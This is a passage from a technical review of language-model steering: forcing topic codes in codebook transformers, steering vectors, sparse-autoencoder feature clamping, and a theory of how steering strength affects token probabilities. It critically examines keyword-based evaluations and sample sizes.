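Readers can usually tell what an English text is about, so Tamkin and colleagues tested whether codes could steer a model's topic. They looked for codes that were active throughout texts on one topic, such as football or dragons, and forced those codes while the model wrote. The steered texts mentioned the topic far more often than unsteered ones. The size of the effect is less certain, because the test only counted keywords, probably in 40 texts per setting, and no other team appears to have repeated it.

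### Finding the codes for a topic

Tamkin and colleagues searched for topic codes in the two language models with attention codebooks and k = 8: the 24-layer model finetuned on Wikipedia and the one-layer model finetuned on TinyStories. They first kept only codes that were active on more than 50 percent of the tokens in a sequence, because a topic usually lasts for a whole passage, while a date or a name takes up only a word or two. For example, one code in the Wikipedia model activates on the name of a month after a preposition, as in "on December 8", and would fail this test. The rule draws on earlier work that linked how quickly activations change along a text to different kinds of linguistic information.

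A code can pass the test without being related to a topic, since style or formatting can also stay the same for a whole passage. So they read other texts on which each remaining code was active and kept the codes that often appeared with the same topic. This left 8 to 18 codes for each of 11 topics. They don't report how many candidates they rejected, or whether they looked for other topics and found no usable codes.

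A code for a topic may not be active on the word for that topic. In a TinyStories sentence about a fire that spreads to some cans and bottles, one fire code is active on "spread to" and on "cans and bottles and", but not on "fire". Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network can store information at nearby tokens and retrieve it through attention when needed. Someone who searches only for codes active on "fire" could therefore miss useful ones.

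The 50 percent rule may also suit this steering method, which forces the codes at every token. Topic codes are already active on most tokens of some texts, so the model was trained on something like this pattern. It would never have been trained on a text in which the code for months was active at every word. But the rule excludes codes that are active on only a few words that signal the topic, and some of those codes might steer the topic too.

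### Replacing one code or all eight

The operator gives the model a prompt, which can be a few words or just the token that marks the start of a text. The operator forces the topic codes at every token of the prompt and at every new token the model generates.

The two interventions are the same as in the two-dimensional example, but with k = 8. The "one code" intervention replaces only the least similar of a head's eight active codes, or several of them if the head has several topic codes. The "all codes" intervention replaces all eight with copies of one topic code, picked at random if the head has more than one.

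These are the results for the Wikipedia model. The percentages are the share of texts that mention the topic.

| Topic | Topic codes | Heads containing them | Unsteered (%) | One code (%) | All codes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 18 | 4 | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 18 | 8 | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Movie | 12 | 5 | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Song | 17 | 11 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

The name "one code" is a little misleading, because the intervention replaces many codes at each token. For video games, the topic's codes lie in only 4 of the model's 384 attention heads, and the intervention replaces 18 of the 32 codes active in those heads. It replaces 18 of 64 for football, 12 of 40 for movies, and 17 of 88 for songs. Within the heads it changes, the intervention therefore replaces a much larger share of the active codes for video games than for songs.

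The "all codes" intervention on video games uses four different codes, with eight copies of each. The other 380 heads still select their own codes and the MLP blocks run as usual, but the forced codes change the inputs to all later layers. Even for songs, the operator directly overwrites fewer than 3 percent of the heads.

On average, the share of texts that mention the topic rises from 14 percent without steering to 44 percent with one code and 86 percent with all codes. The share is higher with all codes than with one for every topic, as expected, since eight copies of a code add up to a vector eight times as long.

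For TinyStories, Tamkin and colleagues report only the "one code" intervention:

| Topic | Topic codes | Unsteered (%) | One code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon | 8 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| Slide | 12 | 2.5 | 95.0 |
| Friend | 9 | 42.5 | 75.0 |
| Flower | 8 | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| Fire | 16 | 2.5 | 100.0 |
| Baby | 15 | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| Princess | 14 | 40.0 | 87.5 |

The average here rises from 13 to 86 percent, so the milder intervention does as well on TinyStories as full replacement does on Wikipedia. This may be because the TinyStories model has a single layer, so no later attention heads can bring back the original subject, whereas the Wikipedia model has hundreds of heads that the intervention leaves unchanged. Children's stories also use a small vocabulary and cover few subjects, which may make a topic easier to introduce. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

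Tamkin and colleagues write in their FAR.AI summary that activating the code for dragons makes the network produce text about dragons "most of the time". The rate was 65 percent, the lowest of the seven TinyStories topics, and it took eight codes rather than one.

### What the steered texts look like

Given the opening "The war was fought", the unsteered Wikipedia model continues with an account of 1914, Austria-Hungary and Serbia. With the video-game codes forced, it first describes a war fought on both sides, but by the end of the sentence it calls the war the second game to feature one-on-one battles. It then writes that critics praised the game. With the football codes forced, it continues the same opening with a professional team in 1946. With the movie codes forced, a text that begins with the publication of a novel turns to a film adaptation with Steven Spielberg in the cast.

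Tamkin and colleagues observe that the topic often appears only after many words, at a point where it fits, even though they force the codes at every token. In the dragon story, a girl called Lily first goes out to explore and flies over some trees, and only then sees a dragon. This is consistent with an intervention that makes words about dragons more likely without making them likely everywhere. The rest of the network still responds to the grammar and the story so far, so "dragon" appears only where a noun of that kind could go.

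This is smoother than inserting a word into finished text, but the model stops writing about the war as soon as it mentions the game. That may be fine for an operator who only wants an article about a video game. An operator who wanted the history of a war with a passing mention of a game would not get it, but the output would still count as a success in the reported rates.

The samples may also come from the milder "one code" intervention. The paper prints one sample for each Wikipedia topic and lists 18, 18, 12 and 17 codes, which are the counts for that intervention. If the samples are from that setting, none of them shows text generated when the operator replaces all eight codes, which produced the highest rates.

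### What the keyword test counts

Tamkin and colleagues classified the texts by searching for keywords. A text counted as being about video games if it contained "game", and about dragons if it contained "dragon". The keywords for football were "football", "soccer", "goal", "stadium", "fifa", "player", "trophy" and "league". For movies they were "movie", "tv", "television", "film" and "media", and for songs they were "song", "music" and "mtv".

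Checking for a topic word is quick and easy to reproduce, but it measures whether a text mentions the topic rather than whether the text is about it. In one of the steered TinyStories samples, a big cake wants to escape and explore the world. It thinks about how to use the slide, then asks its mother for help. This sample counts as a success for the slide codes only because it contains the word "slide".

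The test can also count texts about the wrong topic. An article about a baseball game or a game of chess would pass as a video-game text, and an article about a video game would pass as a football text if it used the word "player". The results don't include scores for the football texts on the video-game keyword, or the reverse, which would have shown how well the codes separate the two topics.

The keyword test can also miss text that is on topic. In the printed sample for songs, the model writes about a Grammy for best gospel album, a studio album and its singles. The passage is clearly about music, but it contains none of the three keywords. If the rest of the text didn't contain one either, the test counted it as a failure.

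Some of the high baselines may come from the word lists. The printed list for princess contains "prince", "crown", "king" and "castle", but not "princess" itself. A search using this list can find "princess" only by matching "prince" inside it, and matching parts of words would also find "king" in "looking" and "talking". That could explain why 40 percent of unsteered children's stories count as being about princesses. The list for friend seems to include the names Tom and Sam, which would help explain its baseline of 42.5 percent.

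The same keyword lists apply to steered and unsteered texts, so these errors alone cannot produce a jump from 0 to 90 percent. But they do make the percentages unreliable and comparisons between topics nearly meaningless. The football list has eight words that count as a success and the video game list has only one, so scores of 95 percent for football and 75 percent for video games don't show that the football codes work better. Text length matters too, because a longer text has more chances to include a keyword, and Tamkin and colleagues do not state the length they used.

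### How many texts did they score?

The paper gives the sample size only as "many" sequences, but it was probably 40 texts per cell. All 26 percentages in the two tables are multiples of 2.5, and one text out of 40 is 2.5 percent. Samples of 50 or 100 texts could not produce some of these figures. Eighty texts could, but only if all 26 counts were even.

On that assumption, when one code was forced per topic, the movie count rose from 11 texts to 17 and the song count from 8 to 13. Both gains could easily be due to chance. By Fisher's exact test, if steering had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 24 percent of the time for movies and 31 percent for songs.

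The other results are much firmer. With the milder intervention, texts about video games rose from 1 to 22, and texts about football from 3 to 19. Friend, the least clear of the TinyStories topics, went from 17 to 30, an increase that would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time. When the operator replaced all eight codes, even movies and songs reached 36 and 34 texts out of 40. The samples are large enough to show that forced codes can change the topic, but too small to estimate the rates precisely. For example, 30 texts out of 40 is 75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 60 to 86 percent.

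The evidence for the milder intervention on Wikipedia therefore comes from two of the four topics. The unsteered model rarely mentioned those two, which left more room for improvement. A larger sample might well show that the movie and song codes also work at this setting, but more weakly.

### Did the text still make sense?

The keyword test would give full marks to a story that repeated the word "fire" fifty times. Later tests of steering commonly score fluency separately, but Tamkin and colleagues did not. They write in the Stanford AI Lab post that steering introduced topics "in a natural way". But in a caption to the TinyStories samples, they write that the generations are "often incoherent", though the topics mostly enter grammatically.

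Both descriptions can be accurate, because a sentence can introduce a topic naturally even if the story as a whole is incoherent. In the fire story, a boy named Timmy loves his new toy and feels like a real fireman. His mother makes him soup and gives him medicine that is supposed to make her feel better. Timmy is then scared that the fire will be gone. Each sentence is grammatical, but the plot is hard to follow.

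The unsteered sample printed beside it, about a trip to buy apples, is coherent. But one sample is weak evidence, and a one-layer model with 21 million parameters probably often writes incoherent stories even without steering. Measuring how much the forced codes reduce coherence would require scoring steered and unsteered stories in the same way.

The lack of quality figures matters most for the "all codes" results, where damage is most likely because steering replaces all of a head's own output. Quality may have dropped as the football result rose from 47.5 to 95 percent, but the published figures don't show how much.

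There was also no control in which the operator forced the same number of unrelated codes. This control would be unlikely to change the conclusion for dragons or fire, since unrelated codes probably wouldn't fill a story with either. It would be more useful for common words such as "friend", and it would show how much of any incoherence comes from overwriting codes in general rather than from the topic codes.

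### How a steering vector did on a similar test

Tamkin and colleagues did not steer the same models with vectors. The nearest comparison is a test from the same year by Turner and colleagues, who made GPT-2 write about weddings. They describe it in *ActAdd Steering Language Models without Optimization*, a summary of their paper. They made a steering vector by subtracting the model's activations on a blank prompt from its activations on the word "weddings". They added the vector while the model continued "I went up to my friend and said", and counted the completions that contained a word such as "wedding", "bride" or "honeymoon".

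At the best layer, more than 90 percent of completions contained one of these words, compared with about 2 percent without steering. The increase was about the same for the TinyStories topics flower and slide, and for football with all eight codes replaced. Turner and colleagues scored 200 completions of 40 tokens at each setting, so their sample was probably five times as large.

The wedding figure has weaknesses too. It covers one topic and one prompt, and it comes from the best of the 48 layers tested. Sampling at each step was also limited to the smallest set of most likely tokens with a combined probability of at least 30 percent. This makes the completions resemble one another, so 200 of them provide less evidence than 200 independent texts would.

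The two experiments used different models, prompts and keywords, so their results cannot be used to rank the methods. However, steering vectors can also produce a high keyword rate. A vector made from two short prompts reached about the same rate as the codes, without any retraining of the model.

A better test of topic control already existed when the codebook paper came out. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts the next token from a weighted sum of "sense vectors" attached to the preceding tokens. To steer it towards a topic, the operator raises the weights of the senses associated with the topic's words, then lowers them as the topic appears. The team generated 500 samples per topic from each model, over a range of steering strengths. They used a trained classifier to judge the topic and MAUVE to compare the quality and diversity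 of the texts with human writing.

The experiment also tested PPLM, a considerably slower method that steers an ordinary transformer by following gradients. The Backpack gave at least as much control over the topic as PPLM, but the unmodified transformer had better MAUVE scores. A keyword count would have measured topic control but missed the difference in MAUVE scores. The same design would work for topic codes, except that the operator would vary the number of replaced codes instead of a continuous strength.

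### Later work on steering with codes

Tamkin and colleagues added a pronoun result in 2024, which seems to be the only extension to another property of ordinary text. Keyword tests suit pronouns better than topics because English has only a few gendered pronouns. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues had listed sentiment, style and logical flow for future work, but no published experiment appears to have forced codes for any of these in a codebook model.

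Several later systems use discrete codes in language models, but in other ways. *Dynamic Latent Routing* (Yu, Su and Abdullah, 2026) describes the closest one, in which language models are trained to choose one of 32 codes for every four tokens. Removing certain codes affected particular subtasks in science questions and six-digit arithmetic. This can show that the model relies on a code, but not that forcing the code would bring up a given topic in free text. On the science questions, longer sequences of codes were also more specific to a topic. If topics depend on such sequences, an operator might have to force several codes in the right order.

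In *Next-Concept Modeling*, Kumbong, Khare and colleagues (2026) use codes to plan a text. Their model first generates a short list of coarse codes for the whole passage, then longer lists that add detail, and finally converts them into words. Their qualitative probes suggest that the coarse codes capture the global structure, so fixing those codes in advance might be a natural way to set a topic. But doing so would mean choosing part of what the model generates, whereas forcing a topic code changes the hidden states of a model that still writes one token at a time.

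*REAL* (2025) uses discrete codes to help choose which attention heads to steer. A separate network turns each head's activations into codes, and training encourages those codes to distinguish text that shows a behaviour from text that does not. Heads whose codes separate the two well are good places to intervene. The language model does not need to use the codes in its own computation.

Other designs control text through a bottleneck outside the usual layers. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes a codebook between the encoder and decoder of T5, a model that reads a whole input before it writes. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) studies a generator controlled by a separate concept code. The code has one part for each attribute, and each part has its own classifier. The designer of such a system has to choose the attributes before training, whereas Tamkin's team found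 the codes for dragons and football afterwards, in models that had learned them without labels.

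## How does a steering vector's effect depend on its strength?

Adding a steering vector requires choosing its strength α. If α is too low, the output doesn't visibly change, and if it is too high, the model writes much the same words whatever the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the effect of values in between for a simplified language model, and their tests on real models mostly agree. Their theory assumes that the vector comes from averages over many texts, one of three common sources.

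### Where the direction comes from

In 2023, Turner and colleagues made steering vectors, like the one for weddings, each from a single pair of prompts. When they added the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate", GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. The subtraction matters because the activations for "Love" also contain much that is unrelated to love, and subtracting the activations for "Hate" removes a lot of it. Adding the activations for the positive prompt alone worked less well.

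Any single pair of prompts also differs in accidental ways, such as how common the two words are. Averaging over many texts cancels most of these accidents. Subramani describes an early use of such a difference of means, which changed the sentiment of Yelp reviews by averaging vectors learned for individual sentences. Researchers now usually average the activations themselves. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had the model Gemma 3 12B write 500 texts that express a concept, such as joy. For contrast they used either 500 texts expressing the opposite or 500 that the model to be steered wrote from an empty prompt. The steering vector is

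v = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation on the concept texts and μ₋ the average on the others. Ten texts of each kind were enough to make a vector that worked.

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are a ready-made list of directions. The weight fᵢ of each feature and the rebuilt activation are

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

SAE(h) = b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training penalizes large weights, so most features have a weight of zero at any one token. The vector dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in text and to pictures of it.

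Once an operator has found the right feature, they can add its decoder direction to the activation as an ordinary steering vector, which *Qwen-Scope* (2026) writes as h + αdᵢ. Templeton and colleagues took seven features that steered Claude successfully and tried to match each one's effect with a difference-of-means vector built from a handful of examples. The simpler vectors did about as well for two of the seven and had no useful effect for the other five, which included secrecy and sycophancy. The comparison favours the SAE, because the team picked cases where its features already worked and gave the other method very few examples. They acknowledge that with more examples the simpler vectors may do as well or better, and think features are mainly valuable for finding concepts that nobody had thought to specify.

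### Clamping a feature

Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature, setting its weight to a chosen value at every token, rather than adding dᵢ at a fixed strength. Their SAE's reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 percent could be missing. To avoid this loss, they kept the reconstruction error, Err(h) = h − SAE(h), and added it back unchanged.

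*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, writes the strength as a multiple α of mᵢ, the largest weight the feature normally reaches. Since the rest of the reconstruction and the error together make up the original activation, the formula reduces to one line:

h′ = h + (α·mᵢ − fᵢ(h))·dᵢ

So clamping also adds a multiple of the decoder direction, but the multiple depends on how active the feature already is. Suppose the feature's maximum is 10 and we clamp it to five times that, or 50. Clamping adds 50dᵢ to a token where the feature was inactive and 42dᵢ to a token where its weight was already 8. Plain addition would add the same amount to both, so the feature would end up stronger on the second token.

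Setting a feature to a value within its normal range rarely did anything interesting. Templeton and colleagues mostly used values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum, and the strength needed differed from feature to feature. They suspect that a concept usually activates several related features at once, so a single feature must be unnaturally strong to have the same effect. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat a single token forever.

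Someone who only wants the direction can add the SAE's decoder vector without reconstructing the activation. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) does this to avoid the error that replacing the activation with the SAE's output could introduce. In *AxBench*, clamping did worse on average than addition, though the gap was smaller in the larger of two models.

### What α does to each word's probability

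Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simple model that assigns a vector h to each context (the tokens so far) and uses a matrix W to turn that vector into one score per vocabulary token. In the training data, each token belongs to exactly one concept, and each context contains tokens of only one concept. In one of their examples, the concepts are lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters, so a lowercase "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG". They assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

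Steering changes the scores from Wh to W(h + αv), which equals Wh + αWv. Since v is a difference of means, Wv is the average score a token gets in the concept contexts minus its average score in the other contexts. A score is the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant shared by all tokens, and softmax ignores shared constants. The steered score of a token z is therefore, up to a constant,

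log p(z) + αM(z)

where p(z) is its unsteered probability after the current prompt. M(z), which Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the log-odds, is the average of log p(z) over the concept contexts minus its average over the other contexts. Softmax exponentiates the scores and makes them sum to 1, so the steered probability is

p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

with the sum running over all tokens z′. If a token is typically 7.4 times as likely in concept contexts as elsewhere, its M is 2, because e² is about 7.4. A strength of 1 multiplies the token's weight by 7.4, and a strength of 2 multiplies it by 7.4 twice, or 55.

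If the prompt and all the contexts used for contrast belong to the opposite concept, steering at α = 1 gives exactly the probabilities the model would give after a concept context. A higher α exaggerates the difference between the two concepts beyond anything in the model's training data.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words and is steered with a vector for fire. Before steering, after a prompt about a kitchen, it gives "fire" a probability of 0.1, "stove" 0.2 and "table" 0.7. Their M values are 2, 1 and −1, respectively. The last column of the table shows the rise in cross-entropy, which is the steered model's average loss on text that follows the original probabilities.

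| α | "fire" (M = 2) | "stove" (M = 1) | "table" (M = −1) | Both fire words | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.55 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 4.69 |

### Why most words peak and then fall

"Stove" is a fire word, yet its probability at α = 2 is almost back to where it started. The words compete for a total probability of 1, and a word gains only while its M is above the average M of all words, weighted by their current probabilities:

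rate of change of p_α(z) = p_α(z)·(M(z) − average M)

In this example, the average starts at −0.3. It rises as steering moves probability towards words with a high M, and reaches 1 at α ≈ 0.88. The probability of "stove" peaks there, at about 0.36, then falls as probability shifts to "fire". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token's probability has a single peak like this, except for tokens with the highest M, whose probability always rises, and those with the lowest, whose probability always falls.

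Words outside the concept have an M of zero or less, so the rising average passes their M first. In this example, the probability of a rare word with M = 0 would peak near α = 0.22. There is therefore a range of strengths in which unrelated words are already becoming less likely while many words for the concept are still likely. Beyond that range, the model stays on the concept but uses fewer and fewer words for it.

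### The concept as a whole

Added together, the target words never fall. Their total follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

p_α(concept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r + ν(α))))

Here r is the log-odds of the concept without steering, which is log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, for the fire words. ν(α) grows with α at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average outside it. In the example, this difference rises only from 2.3 to 3, so ν is nearly a straight line and the curve is close to a standard sigmoid. The same increase in α therefore changes the concept's probability a lot when that probability is near 0.5, but little when it is near 0 or 1.

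This also helps explain why the output can change abruptly while the probabilities change smoothly. If the model always picks the most likely word, it writes "table" up to α ≈ 0.63, then "stove" until about 0.69, and "fire" after that. The sudden flips in Subramani's sentiment examples probably have the same cause. Random sampling makes the changes more gradual, but a concept can still become many times more likely without appearing in a few dozen samples.

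### What steering costs near zero, and what happens far from it

For small α, cross-entropy rises with the square of the strength:

rise in cross-entropy ≈ ½·Var(M)·α²

Var(M) is the variance of M under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over contexts. For the kitchen prompt it is 1.21, so the loss rises by about 0.6α². The rise is 0.006 at α = 0.1 and 0.026 at α = 0.2, a little over four times as much. Very weak steering therefore barely increases the loss. The formula has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is at the minimum of its loss, where the curve is flat.

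Steering necessarily makes a model worse on average over its training data, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude, but it can improve predictions on some kinds of text. For example, Turner and colleagues found that their wedding vector improved GPT-2's predictions on documents about weddings.

Real transformers differ most from the simplified model at very high strengths, because every layer normalizes its input to a fixed length. The later layers can therefore add only vectors of limited size to the residual stream, however large α is. As α grows, αv eventually outweighs everything else, and the final normalization leaves only its direction. For example, with v = (0, 1) and α = 100, two prompts with activations (3, 1) and (−2, 4) have steered activations (3, 101) and (−2, 104). Scaled to length 1, these are (0.03, 1.00) and (−0.02, 1.00), which are almost indistinguishable.

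As the steering strength grows without bound, the model's next-token probabilities approach a distribution that depends only on v and is the same after every prompt. Cross-entropy therefore levels off, but at a very high value, because the predictions no longer depend on the prompt.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, sycophancy, coding and mathematics, usually at a middle layer.

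To look for the peaks, they fixed a prompt and tracked the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. As α increased, most of these probabilities rose, peaked and fell, while a few kept rising. The tokens that were likely at this strength fitted the concept, such as "murderous" and "terror" for evil, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. However, choosing tokens by their probability at a high strength leaves out most unrelated words, so these plots provide little evidence about whether unrelated words peak earlier, as the theory predicts.

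An experiment by Turner and colleagues gives some evidence on the unrelated words. In the theory, an unrelated word's M is negative if the contrast texts include its concept and zero otherwise. The wedding vector used a blank prompt for contrast, so it should raise wedding words a lot and lower no other group in particular. On 500 web documents, the tokens that rose most were mainly about weddings. Those that fell most had no obvious theme and changed less.

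To check for the sigmoid, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether each completion expressed the concept. The curves were mostly S-shaped. The judge's instructions were as lenient as the keyword counts for topic codes, because one related word was enough, even in a text that made no sense.

The cross-entropy results are the clearest. On a million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then leveled off at high strengths.

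The theory fits the results less well in several cases. Steering at an early layer gave erratic curves, and fewer of the tokens that peaked or came to dominate were related to the concept. Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and "lying" gave messier curves than "joy". In some settings, a dash or a full stop was the most likely token over a range of strengths, so the text degenerated and the concept became rarer before becoming more common again.

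One exception was partly a measurement error. When the team steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the evil score rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. Most of it disappeared after the team gave the judge stricter instructions and examples. The correction is reasonable, but the team made it after seeing a curve that didn't fit the pattern, and the curves that fit may contain similar errors.

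A more basic limit is that the theory doesn't reliably predict which tokens will dominate at high strength. It predicts those with the highest M, which was correct when the team steered the last layer but generally not at middle layers, where operators usually steer. Later layers transform the vector before it reaches the output, and the simplified model has no such layers. The theory does predict the shapes of the curves well.

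It also covers only difference-of-means vectors, though SAE directions seem to behave similarly. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steers a model towards seven types of question. For every type, the output matched the target better as α increased, but fluency fell once α was large.

### Choosing one strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing α in two steps:

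1. Find the highest strength at which the model still works, before its probability collapses onto a few tokens or its output stops depending on the prompt.
2. Between zero and that strength, choose the α that makes the concept most common without exceeding a quality budget, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

In the theory, the concept's probability keeps rising with α, so the second step usually means choosing the highest strength within the budget. The operator still has to run the model at several strengths, but over a limited range.

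Other researchers use simpler rules. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) measures the steered behaviour at evenly spaced values of α between −2 and 2 and picks the largest α before the improvement stops. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) sets α so that the added vector is about 15 percent as long as the activation. If the activation has length 100 and v has length 0.5, that gives α = 30. A percentage like this is easier to transfer to another model than a bare number. Turner and colleagues, for instance, used a strength of 1 for their wedding vector, well below their typical range.

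Even the percentage depends on how many tokens the operator steers. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers a random share of the tokens. The best α tended to be higher when the share was smaller.

### Strengths that adapt to the prompt

A fixed α cannot suit every prompt, because the α at which a word's probability peaks depends on the unsteered probabilities. For the kitchen prompt, "stove" peaked at α = 0.88. If another prompt gives "fire" 0.4, "stove" 0.4 and "table" 0.2, with the same M values, the average M is already 1, so "stove" is at its peak without steering and any positive α makes it less likely.

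*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) limits how far steering may move the model's predictions. From a fixed set of strengths, it picks the largest one that keeps the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the unsteered and steered next-token probabilities below a threshold. In the three-word example, this divergence equals the rise in cross-entropy. If the threshold is 0.5 and the choices are 0.5, 1 and 2, the kitchen prompt gets α = 0.5, since α = 1 would give a divergence of 0.73. The second prompt gets α = 1, with a divergence of 0.42. The rule can therefore allow stronger steering on a prompt that is already close to the concept, but it does not aim for any particular amount of the concept.

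*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) instead weakens steering when the activation already points towards the desired behaviour. It also switches steering off when a prompt resembles the texts that produced the direction less than any prompt in a reference set does. This is a sensible precaution, since the direction may represent something else in unfamiliar text.

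Adaptation can also happen token by token. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier at each steered layer to tell text with an unwanted behaviour, such as toxicity, from neutral text. The classifier's output g(h), a number between 0 and 1, scales the steering at each token:

h ← h + g(h)·αv

With α = 4, a token that the classifier scores at 0.9 receives 3.6v, and one scored at 0.05 receives only 0.2v. The gate adds very little computation and works with other steering methods, because it only blends the original activation with the steered one. One weakness is that the classifier is trained on averages over whole texts but applied to single tokens. The team chose averages because it is often unclear which words make a text toxic.

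A gate like this suits removing a behaviour, because the behaviour can be detected in the model when it arises. It is less useful for introducing a topic such as weddings into arbitrary text, where nothing in the prompt indicates that steering is needed. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues do, however, demonstrate a conditional version in an image generator, which steers towards pears only if the prompt is about fruit. In both cases, the operator still sets the overall α.

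Two further designs vary the strength over time or across coordinates. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) starts with strong steering and reduces it as the text grows, mainly to avoid disrupting multi-step reasoning. It also rescales each steered activation to its original length. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies selected coordinates of the activation instead of adding a vector, and makes the largest changes to those that best separate the two kinds of text. The size of each change therefore depends on the current activation.

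### Learning the strength along with the direction

An operator can learn α during training instead of searching for it. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train α and the vector v together. They start from a random vector and adjust it by gradient descent until the steered model reproduces example responses that contain the concept, using 72 examples per concept. Earlier methods of this kind trained only the vector, then sampled hundreds of responses per concept to find a good strength. Bao and colleagues use the learned α without further tuning.

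Vectors trained with α left at 1 barely steer. Bao and colleagues' analysis of training suggests why. They start v with entries of about 1/√n, where n is the number of entries in an activation, or about 0.02 when n is 2,000. The activation's entries do not shrink as n grows, so with α = 1 the vector is too small to matter at first. An initial α proportional to √n, about 45 here, brings αv to a comparable size. The analysis also shows that the learning rates for α and v should be inversely related, so α can be updated in large steps and v in small ones.

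In their experiments, results were best when α started above √n and had a higher learning rate than v. Finding these settings also takes a search, but only once for each layer of a model, and the same settings can then be reused for every new concept.

Bao and colleagues also steered fewer tokens, and found that steering only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt best balanced expressing the concept with following the instruction. The generated tokens don't need steering, because attention carries the change to them from the prompt. A vector trained to steer every token can't simply be reused at these four positions, because the best direction for them is different.

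The learned α is a single number for all prompts, so it does not adjust when the peak moves with the prompt. The operator can change α after training. Bao and colleagues tried 80 and 50 percent of the learned value on vectors that steer every token, but this only traded off resistance to prompts that try to suppress the concept against accuracy on other tasks.

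## What sets the strength of a forced code?

An operator who adds a steering vector has to choose α, and the best value depends on the layer, the concept and the prompt. A single code doesn't require this search, as Tamkin and colleagues argue, because training has already set its length. But the strength of the whole intervention also depends on how many codes the operator replaces, and where. When they tried two settings on Wikipedia topics, an average of 44 percent of texts mentioned the topic with the milder setting and 86 percent with the stronger.

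A code's length comes largely from the reconstruction loss, which pushes the sum of the k active codes towards the activation, so each code has to supply only part of it. If eight active codes are equally long and perpendicular to one another, each is about 35 percent (1/√8) as long as their sum. With k = 64, each is 12.5 percent as long. Forcing a single code is therefore a weaker intervention in a model with a larger k, and k is fixed before the operator starts steering.

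At a fixed length, a code's effect on a topic's probability also depends on how likely the topic already was. If forcing a code adds 2 to the log-odds of a topic, a probability of 5 percent rises to 28 percent, and a probability of 50 percent rises to 88 percent. Steering vectors follow the same S-shaped curve.

### What the operator can still vary

The most obvious way to control the strength is to change how many of the k active codes are replaced. With k = 8, the operator can put anywhere from zero to eight copies of a topic code into a head. The video-game codes lie in four heads, so even with only one topic code per head there are 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations, many more than the two reported settings suggest. Some heads probably matter more than others, so the operator would have to run the model to find out which combinations are stronger.

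The second control is the number of codebooks. Tamkin and colleagues argue that codes make it easier to find where to intervene, since the texts that activate a code show what its part of the network responds to. But readable codes don't fully settle where to intervene. In the state-machine experiment, three MLP layers had readable state codes, yet swapping the code in only one of them did little.

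The operator also chooses the tokens at which to force the code. In the topic experiments, the code is forced at every token, but an operator could stop once the topic has appeared or force the code at a random share of tokens. Either would weaken the intervention without changing the code, but Tamkin and colleagues report no tests of this kind.

Finally, the operator can rescale the code. If c is the topic code and w is the active code it replaces, the change to the codebook's output is

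βc − w

Ordinary forcing sets β = 1. With β = 0, the operator only deletes w, and with β = 2, the topic code has twice its learned length. Letting β take any value makes the intervention continuous again, so one must again search for a good magnitude. It also takes the network outside its training, in which a code was always either absent or present at full length, so a code at half length might have half the effect or almost none.

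### Eight copies are longer than eight codes

Replacing all the active codes with copies of one code changes the strength in a way that is easy to miss. The following is a derivation, not a finding from the codebook experiments. It assumes that all codes have length 1 and that every pair of active codes has the same cosine similarity, ρ. The squared length of their sum consists of k squared lengths, each equal to 1, and k(k−1) dot products, each equal to ρ. The length is therefore

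|c₁ + … + c_k| = √(k + k(k−1)ρ)

The sum of eight codes has length √8, or about 2.8, if the codes are perpendicular (ρ = 0), and length 8 if they are identical (ρ = 1). The table gives the length for other values of ρ.

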